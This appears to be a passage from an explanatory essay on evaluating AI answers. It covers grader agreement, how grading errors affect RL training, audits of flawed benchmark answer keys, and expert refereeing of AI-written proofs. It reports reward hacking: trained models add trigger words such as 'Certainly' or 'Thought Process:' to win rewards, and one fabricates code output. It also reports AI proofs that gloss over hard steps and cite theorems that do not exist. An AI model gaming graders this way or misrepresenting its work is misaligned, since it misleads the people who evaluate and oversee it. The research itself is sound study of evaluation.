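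In one study, eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones. Ranking the models didn't require a high pi, however. One of the text-matching programs, which only checked whether a reference answer appeared in the response, had a pi of 0.64 and still ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did.

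Pi also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of answers that are right. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, pi is 0.79 when 77.3% of the answers are right but only 0.45 when 95% are. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with this share, so a report should give them even if it also gives pi.

### What the same errors do in training

GRPO, a widely used training method, uses the grader's verdicts as rewards and makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the same question. Suppose grading errors are random, with rates that depend only on whether the answer is right. With the error rates from the running example, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.02. The model learns from the difference, which is 0.88 instead of 1, so the learning signal is multiplied by J. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO normally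 also divides rewards by their spread, which changes the factor somewhat.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues worked out mathematically when random errors slow learning and when they reverse it. The model still improves if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. Their coding experiments supported this, although false acceptances did somewhat more harm than false rejections at the same J.

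Models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, which Gupta and Joshi include in their October 2026 review of 58 studies. When the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. When they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, which lowers J to zero, the model didn't learn.

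The result may not hold for other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards. Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance of wrong rewards may therefore come from what the models learned before this training.

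Small error rates can still be worth fixing. The review describes TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the responses a rule-based grader rejects. Correcting these false rejections raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5, and each training step took 6% longer. The TinyV paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the checker let through.

Wrong reference answers can do more damage than random flips, especially if they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of such answers rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers replaced in this way, while Llama learned the wrong answers. These findings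 may be compatible, since a model can improve on its starting point and still end up below a model trained on correct answers.

A grader's systematic errors depend on something in the response, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to cause or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training two small models to add and subtract decimals, planting one kind of error at a time in an otherwise perfect grader. When the grader rejected right answers containing a particular formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader.

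False acceptances had worse effects. With a perfect grader, a model's accuracy reached 85.6%. When the grader also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model opened its responses with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but it could learn little more because nearly every response earned the reward. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

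Random false acceptances reward wrong answers that have nothing in common, so they don't teach the model any particular habit. If a certain word always earns the reward, the model learns to use it, and the grader's specificity falls as the habit spreads. The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, accepting near misses unevenly around the right value caused a collapse, while accepting them evenly caused only a plateau, even though it let through more wrong answers.

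Real graders have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted responses consisting only of a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. The model being trained came to answer "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. A validation sample from before training would contain few such responses, so experts need to regrade new samples as training proceeds. Occasionally using a reliable grader also helps, but Egashira and colleagues had to use a perfect one every second step to prevent a collapse, and the model still kept producing the trigger word.

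## Auditing the answer key

Expert answer keys contain more mistakes than one might expect. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 faulty keys among 99 physics questions, and researchers have found similar faults in the tests that check programming answers.

Checking every question is seldom practical. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, points out that MMLU alone has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. At five minutes each, they would take specialists more than 1,100 hours. Auditors therefore usually start with the questions that look most suspicious:

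1. They flag questions that strong models repeatedly miss, especially if several models give the same answer and it differs from the key.
2. They send each flagged question to a specialist, who outlines or works out a solution before reading the reference.
3. The specialist decides whether the failure is a key error, a grader error or a model error.
4. If the question or reference answer is faulty, the specialist repairs it, or drops the question if there is no defensible repair.
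5. The testers regrade the old responses if only the reference answer has changed. If the wording has changed, they have to run the models again.

### Which questions to flag

A question that every model fails is much more likely than others to have a bad key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this with VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. For 13% of all the questions, at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, the share was 53%. One of these failed questions had the official answer "dissecting worm", which two people had given, while the models' answers included "examining specimen".

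The pattern also holds in medicine. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose its own answer to each of 612 medical questions and then rated the key, without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of Claude's 136 objections.

| Questions | Checked | Objection upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models failed | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
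| All twelve models passed (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 keys were plainly wrong, and 3 were out of date. Another 37 questions had a second answer that was just as defensible, and 63 were ambiguous or flawed. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points but hardly changed the ranking.

When models repeatedly fail a question, that is a reason to check the answer key, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. Researchers reviewed every question that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions they reviewed were hard, needed a picture, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

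Agreement among models on a different answer is stronger evidence that the key is wrong. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint in which they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve gave the same answer, different from the key's, on 69 questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models were right in 61. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models.

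One of the wrong keys was for a question about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both would fall. The models correctly answered that only net exports would fall. The purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports, so GDP does not change.

When all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the key was therefore wrong at least 91% of the time (63 of 69), but this test missed most of the wrong keys. The questions included 85 whose keys human annotators had corrected for MMLU-Redux, a hand-checked set of 5,700 MMLU questions from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). All twelve models opposed the original key on only 34 of these. The test would miss an error if even one model chose the key's wrong answer, or if the models disagreed among themselves.

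The annotators had missed errors too, since 29 of the 63 wrong keys Yue and Vance found were new. The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of the total. If each search found errors independently of the other, there would be about 157 wrong keys (85 × 63/34), or 2.9% of the questions. The two searches together found 114. The true number is probably higher than 157, because both searches are likely to find the same obvious errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions have errors, but that includes other kinds of fault.

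Agreement is much weaker evidence on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. The unanimous answer differed from the key on 13.4% of these questions in MedQA, a widely used medical test, and on 79.0% in the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those disagreements may be key errors, but an auditor who always trusted the unanimous answer over the key would probably ruin the harder test.

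### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led group, published an audit of six physics benchmarks. For four of them, reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam) and one on the other two of these four. For the remaining two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (which covers the theory of solids and similar materials), specialists checked questions whether or not the model had passed them.

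The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Sol. Scores are averages over four attempts, except for the first CritPt score, which averages five.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Key errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
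| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The first three benchmarks take their questions from public sources such as textbooks and exams. Of the 152 failures the reviewers examined there, 148 were grader or key errors. Most of the grader errors came from the rule-based programs for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which rejected correct answers written in an equivalent form, such as the rope tension. On HLE-Physics, where a language model compares the answers, nearly all the errors were in the questions and keys. The 86 faulty questions make up 43% of the 202 text-only questions in that set. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which judged about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

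Some answer-key errors are easy to see on inspection. One HLE-Physics question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are those between pairs of stars. The reference answer was −√2, but neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative. The expert had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line, which should have given 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. The model replied that the answer could not be determined, and the grader rejected this because the answer in the key was 33 ns.

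Other faults need a specialist's review. One CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use for its particles' spins. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the full energy formula, which made the convention clear without making the physics easier.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures on the first four benchmarks. They labeled 56 of these differently, and a third person settled the disagreements. In 34 of the 56, the two reviewers disagreed only about whether the answer key or the grader was wrong. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. If the third reviewer had attributed all 22 to the model, at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%) would have been model errors, instead of the 12 that Ansari and colleagues report. However,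 the reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, so they may have agreed in some cases because they had read the same suggestion.

CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence of the effect of repairs alone. The specialists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after, so the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% comes almost entirely from the repairs, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

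### Why CritPt scores rose before any repair

CritPt's official reference answers are secret, and its grading service reports only a total score. The specialists therefore solved the 56 challenges themselves and used their own answers as the key. With the questions as originally worded, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against this key, compared with the 32.3% that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had reported. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised the score by only five points.

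The choice of questions can't explain most of that gap. CritPt has 70 challenges, and the specialists left out 14 because nobody on the team had the time or expertise for them. If the model had failed all 14 on every attempt, its score would have been 82.6% × 56/70, or 66.1%, still more than twice the reported figure. At least 34 of the 50 points must come from the new key, the new grader or differences in how the testers ran the model.

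Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation and note that it fits the grader errors they found on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but without the official answers, nobody outside the benchmark can tell whether the original grader rejected right answers or compared them with wrong reference answers. The new key might also share a model's mistakes, because the specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results. A separate audit by Anthropic gives some reassurance. Its experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

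### FrontierMath and TheoPhysEval

Mathematicians review each FrontierMath problem before it enters the test. When Epoch AI had reviewers recheck a random sample, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI says most of these flags are probably valid and promises a full human review before any new scores.

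Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in the main set and 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier. The changelog doesn't sort the errors by type, so it's unclear how many of the old reference answers were wrong. If all 147 affected problems had wrong reference answers, a model that solved every problem would have scored 58% on the old version.

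The first estimate of 1 in 20 was far too low, perhaps because a second reviewer can find a solution convincing without redoing it. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. The later figure of 42% may also include smaller defects that the earlier reviewers wouldn't have counted.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The researchers first marked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrong on several problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to all of these problems were right, and its score was 49 out of 50.

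These corrections are convincing because the people who wrote the original answers made the changes. The test also requires numbers that are hard to guess, so the corrected calculations were unlikely to match Astra's by chance. The one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve.

After the final runs, an automated check of the answers found two more questions that didn't fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues changed the grading to accept every convention that the five tested models had used. This is fair to those five, but it could mark a later model's answer wrong for using another reasonable convention. Adding the missing convention to each question would be a more lasting fix.

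### Why checking only failures raises the score

An audit that looks only at rejected answers can turn failures into passes, but it can never turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a grader accepts 70 of a model's 100 answers. Specialists check the other 30 and find that 15 were right and the key was wrong. The testers can credit those answers or drop the questions, and the results differ slightly:

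| What the testers do | Right | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Credit the 15 answers | 85 | 100 | 85% |
| Drop the 15 questions | 70 | 85 | 82.4% |
| Credit the 15, then also reject 5 accepted answers that matched a wrong key | 80 | 100 | 80% |

The last row requires someone to check the 70 accepted answers. Without that check, the audit overstates the model's score by five points. The original 70% was further from the true score, so auditing only the rejected answers can still improve a score, but the remaining error always favours the model.

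How often a wrong answer matches a wrong key depends on the answer format. A model that guesses among four options will match a wrong key a quarter of the time. A wrong number will rarely match unless the model and the expert made the same mistake, such as forgetting the square root in the stone problem. But an expert's mistake may well be a common one, so a numerical format doesn't remove the risk.

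CMT-Benchmark shows that auditing only the questions a model consistently fails can miss many faulty ones. Before any repairs, the grader had accepted at least one of GPT-5.6-Sol's four answers on 36 of the 50 questions and rejected all four on the other 14. The specialists found faults in 30 questions, so an audit of only those 14 would have missed at least 16 faulty ones. An accepted answer to a faulty question isn't always wrong, because a model may guess which convention the question writer had in mind. But the grader's acceptance of an answer doesn't establish that the key is sound.

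On HLE-Physics, the reviewers didn't check the 104 of 202 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed at least once during the audit run. These questions all stayed in the corrected test, along with 12 where reviewers had found a grader or model error. About 90% of the questions in the corrected test are therefore there because this model could answer them.

Before the audit, the grader accepted 382 of 808 responses (202 questions with four attempts each), or 47.3%. Afterwards it accepted 365 of 464, or 78.7%. The score rose although the number of accepted responses fell, because the reviewers had removed 86 questions that the model mostly failed. Removing broken questions is reasonable, but 78.7% probably somewhat overestimates how the model would do on new, sound questions of the same kind. The CMT-Benchmark score doesn't have this problem, since specialists reviewed every question and kept nearly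 all of them.

One-sided audits can also distort comparisons between models. If auditors check only one model's failures, they will find the errors in the answer key that hurt that model and may miss those that hurt its competitors. *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses a set of Dutch word puzzles, at first reviewed the answers marked wrong for only some of its models. It called this practice unfair, reviewed every other answer that had appeared at least six times, and rescored all the experiments with the longer list of accepted answers. Rare right answers could still go uncredited, but the rule for reviewing answers no longer depended on which model had given them.

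Checking a random sample of the accepted answers would take modest effort and reveal most of these problems. Ansari and colleagues' four one-sided audits left 252 accepted questions unchecked. If specialists had reviewed a random 60 of these and found no errors in the key, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 252 had such errors. The specialists would have to solve the questions themselves, since comparing the accepted answers with the key again would only confirm that they match.

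### How far models can help

Models are already useful for finding suspicious questions, as the FrontierMath review showed. Letting models decide which answer keys are wrong is riskier, because the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measures this risk. Three models looked at images and voted on 100 cases in which another model's answer had differed from the stored label. People had already established that the model was wrong in 45 of these cases and the label in 37. The three voting models missed only 1 of the 37 bad labels, but they also discarded 15 of the 45 real model errors. In 12 of those 15, the majority contradicted the correct label, so testers who used these votes to clean up a benchmark would have excused about a quarter of the model's real mistakes.

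The medical audit in *From Small to Large* could have a similar blind spot. Claude found no faults in the 60 questions that all twelve models had passed, which is good evidence that it doesn't object to keys at random. This is weaker evidence that the keys are right, because if all twelve models share a misconception with a question's author, Claude may well share it too.

Asking a second model to argue the other side may be a weak safeguard. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Giving the models documents with contrary evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes across three medical tests, but only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. A model auditor should therefore search for evidence against its own answer. A person should still make the final decision, because the contrary evidence left most of the wrong votes unchanged.

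Model auditors can also raise too many objections. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers, after detailed checks of 659 of them. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims about papers Torrey knew. One supposed error was a statement that simulations matched observations, which Torrey considered perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Durrett complains that experts spent their time correcting the AI's mistakes. A few examples can't establish an error rate for all 872, and a paper's broad claims are harder to judge than a single reference answer. Even so, a specialist has to check each false alarm about a key, which could take a day on a research-level problem.

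A model's objection is most useful when it gives the specialist something specific to check, such as a line in the reference solution where a sign changes or a missing condition that would alter the answer. To avoid being swayed by the objection, the specialist can attempt the problem before reading it. The auditors should also include some questions that the model under test got right, without labelling them.

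## Checking written reasoning by hand and what it costs

Even a fully audited answer key doesn't check the written reasoning, so someone has to read the reasoning itself. If the task is to prove a given statement, the argument is the only thing to grade. Researchers also use expert readings to measure the accuracy of cheaper methods, so the experts' reading time and error rate matter.

### How experts grade a proof

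Projects that grade by hand differ in the details, but a careful one works roughly like this:

1. The organisers match each solution to a specialist in its subject and hide which model wrote it.
2. The specialist reads every step and checks that each cited theorem exists and applies.
3. The specialist marks each fault and decides whether it is an error or a gap.
4. A valid argument gets full credit even if it takes a different route from the reference solution.
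5. A second specialist grades the same solution independently.
6. If the two disagree, a third specialist or an editor decides.

An error is a false claim, while a gap is a missing justification for a claim that may well be true. In the falling-stone problem, writing t = h/g is an error. Going from t² = 4 to t = 2 without ruling out −2 is a gap, though a trivial one. Gaps are harder to grade because every proof leaves something out, and the reader has to decide how much a proof can acceptably omit.

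Written rules help with this. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 people with olympiad experience grade 5,062 proofs by language models, mostly for school competition problems. The researchers wrote down which omissions a correct proof could contain, then revised the rules after trying them on about 300 proofs. Judges could also decline a proof they weren't qualified to grade, or mark a verdict as uncertain.

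### First Proof

In First Proof, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, this batch had no funding or formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes unclear how much a mathematician had helped the AI. The result was therefore vague, with the models together solving "at least six" of the ten.

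In June, for *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves and had experts referee every solution. Each of the ten new problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had already checked. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. All four systems had 24 hours and no human help. One harness crashed on one problem, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

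Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees reported on each solution, which they knew only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. The editors turned the reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution passed if it received either of the first two.

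Some referees asked where the boundaries between ratings lay. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field repairing it. The solution needed minor revisions if the referee would trust the repair without checking it, and major revisions if someone would have to review the repair. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations were.

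In one solution, a referee found an unclear step that turned out to follow immediately from a textbook formula, so the solution passed. Another solution relied on a claim about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) and cited two sources for it, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, so they failed the solution.

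| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus may have done worse than it should have because timeouts seem to have corrupted parts of its run.

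The referees did disagree, but the editors' summaries describe no case where one referee would have passed a solution and another would have failed it. For example, the referees debated whether to reject the matroid solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. But Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that some answers fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold", and gives ProofCouncil a score of six or seven and ChatGPT four or five. In the published verdicts, ProofCouncil scored six and ChatGPT scored five.

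"Minor revisions" also covered very different faults. All three referees gave this rating to one mathematically correct solution because of missing citations. Several solutions to a geometry problem followed a published paper closely, in places line by line, without proper credit. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected a paper that did this at once.

For the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). They found that seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but only four had adequate citations.

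The third batch also penalised wrong proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5 and 0 for no submission. Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that negative scores account for the burden of reading a wrong proof. It also warns against pooling the two batches, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

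### QEDBench and the hours per proof

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026) applies hand grading to a larger set of easier problems. Five models attempted 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. All 48 evaluators had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and they graded only problems in the fields they published in. Two experts graded each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements. For every solution, an evaluator gave a score, a justification and a marked-up copy showing the errors.

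The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure scored 0.25, and one with a lapse in exposition scored 0.9. Proofs needed at least 0.9 to pass, and 67.7% did. Average scores make the results look better than pass rates do, because a proof with a fatal flaw can still earn 0.75. This happened often in analysis, where a proof could be well organised but still mix up two kinds of convergence.

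The graders sometimes seemed stricter than their instructions. The rubric let solutions skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, but graders often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the main derivation or assumed that a graph was finite. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts wanted more rigour than the rubric required. For the finite graph, a simpler explanation is that the assumption was an error, because the problem also covered infinite graphs. The same grades were later used to test language models as graders, and some of the models passed far more proofs than the experts did.

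Five attempts at each of 272 problems make 1,360 solutions. The evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours on them, or about 45 minutes per solution. If two experts read each one, a single reading took a little over 20 minutes. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since 1,000 hours is a minimum and runs that produced no proof scored 0 automatically.

First Proof took much longer. Its 30 referees worked for two days, which is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions, not counting the editors' work. *The Open Proof Corpus* doesn't give hours, but its judges finished in four weeks. Even if all 13 had worked eight hours every day, they would have spent less than 35 minutes per proof.

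| Project | Level of the problems | Solutions | Readers for each | Expert time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Mostly school competitions | 5,062 | 1, or 2 for about a tenth | Under 35 minutes |
| QEDBench | University courses | About 1,360 | Usually 2 | About 45 minutes |
| First Proof, second batch | Research | 39 | 2 or 3 | About 12 hours |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 to generate, or about $12 each. Twelve hours of a specialist's time costs far more at any plausible rate of pay.

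### Where the time goes

Qualified referees for solutions to research problems are hard to find. The First Proof organisers asked the people who set the problems to suggest referees, and still needed several rounds of invitations to get three for each problem. A referee of one solution about von Neumann algebras, a branch of analysis, wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand it. In such a small field, the best-qualified referee may be the person who set the problem. One referee of the geometry problem was shocked that a solution did not cite the referee's own paper. A referee who has written on the topic is well placed to notice copying, but may find it harder to judge an unfamiliar approach fairly.

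The amount of text adds to the work of checking. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on ten problems in number theory, received 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs, an average of 21 pages per submission, and over a million lines of code. At ten minutes a page, reading all the proofs once would take 800 hours. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) say in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that they had the time and money for only one human evaluator per part of a submission.

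A reader also can't save time by comparing the solution with the reference, because two correct proofs may have little in common. One First Proof problem asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers. Three systems each gave a different interpretation, none matching the human one, and all three passed.

Another problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil's solution missed that result but proved the inequality for p = 1/k with any whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k of at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees passed the solution, but a grader looking for the reference result would have rejected it.

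Fluent writing can hide where a proof fails. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". One matroid solution was generally clear but had only a vague paragraph in place of the crucial step. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, and only 114 included a statement that the model had failed to solve the problem.

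Checking citations takes time because the reader has to open the cited work to see whether it supports the claim. In one First Proof solution, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. A solution to a probability problem cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble spotting the error. Referees reported missing or incorrect citations in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

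A second reader roughly doubles the work, and resolving disagreements adds more. The First Proof referees spent a long time trying to prove the doubtful claim about matroids, because their verdict depended partly on how hard it would be to prove.

### How often expert readers are wrong

The best estimate comes from *The Open Proof Corpus*, where two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

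0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p ≈ 5%.

Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so judges probably made most of their mistakes on wrong proofs. Judges marked 57% of the proofs wrong. If every mistake was an overlooked error, a judge missed the flaw in roughly 8–9% of the wrong proofs. Two independent judges would then both miss it less than 1% of the time. In practice, when a flaw is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other is more likely to miss it too, so all these figures are probably too low.

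The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' audit disagreed at a similar rate about whether the model was wrong, in 11% of the cases that two of them reviewed. Readers agree much less when they have to identify the first false step instead of giving an overall verdict.

None of these projects gave readers different amounts of time for the same proofs, so how a deadline affects accuracy remains unknown. Howlett notes that journal review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, while the First Proof referees had two days. Much of that half-year is probably waiting time, but a referee with a longer deadline can also put a proof aside and return to a doubtful step.

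### Helping readers without misleading them

Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily help people judge its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them with the model's justification and half without. The students did no better with the justification, judging correctly 80.9% of the time with it and 83.6% without it. Each figure rests on 152 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance.

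Zhu and colleagues also tested whether clearer wording would help readers catch errors, this time with language models as the readers. Changing only the style didn't help. Training a model on people's preferences could make its errors harder to catch. In one model's answers to school mathematics problems, readers shown the justification caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. After preference training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong justifications more fluent and so more convincing. It did help to compare a response with the model's other attempts at the same question and rewrite the justification to bring out the inconsistencies.

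Layout seems to matter more than style. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. With ordinary text, they detected 73.5% of the errors and took 64.7 seconds per solution. With an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the steps using it, they detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds.

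The diagram made people faster and better at finding errors. However, the researchers had planted the errors in solutions of four to seven steps, and a 12-page research proof would be much harder to turn into a diagram. Also, 450 of their 500 solutions were wrong, so the results provide little evidence of how often readers would reject a sound argument.

For longer proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges summaries in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model, listed suspected gaps without giving a verdict. The judges reported working faster and finding errors more accurately. The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own, before and after introducing the summaries. Agreement didn't change significantly, which they took as evidence that the summaries hadn't biased the judges.

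This check is reassuring but indirect. If the summaries had helped judges find many errors that o4-mini also recognised, agreement should have risen. It didn't change, so the summaries may have had little effect on verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues also didn't measure how much time the summaries saved.

The Ramanujan Challenge relied more heavily on help from models. Its evaluators read model-written summaries, paid special attention to the issues flagged in them, and asked a model about gaps in the proofs. Sorani and colleagues say the evaluators still assessed each submission in full. But each part had only one evaluator, so there was no second verdict to help detect whether a summary had misled someone. A better test of the summaries would give them to a random half of the evaluators, include some false alarms, and compare how long each half took and how many errors it missed.

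## How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

A grader who checks only against an answer key will mark a right answer correct even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. Published estimates of how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning range from about 1% to 69%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as a flaw and whom they trust to find it.

### Labels for 237 physics solutions

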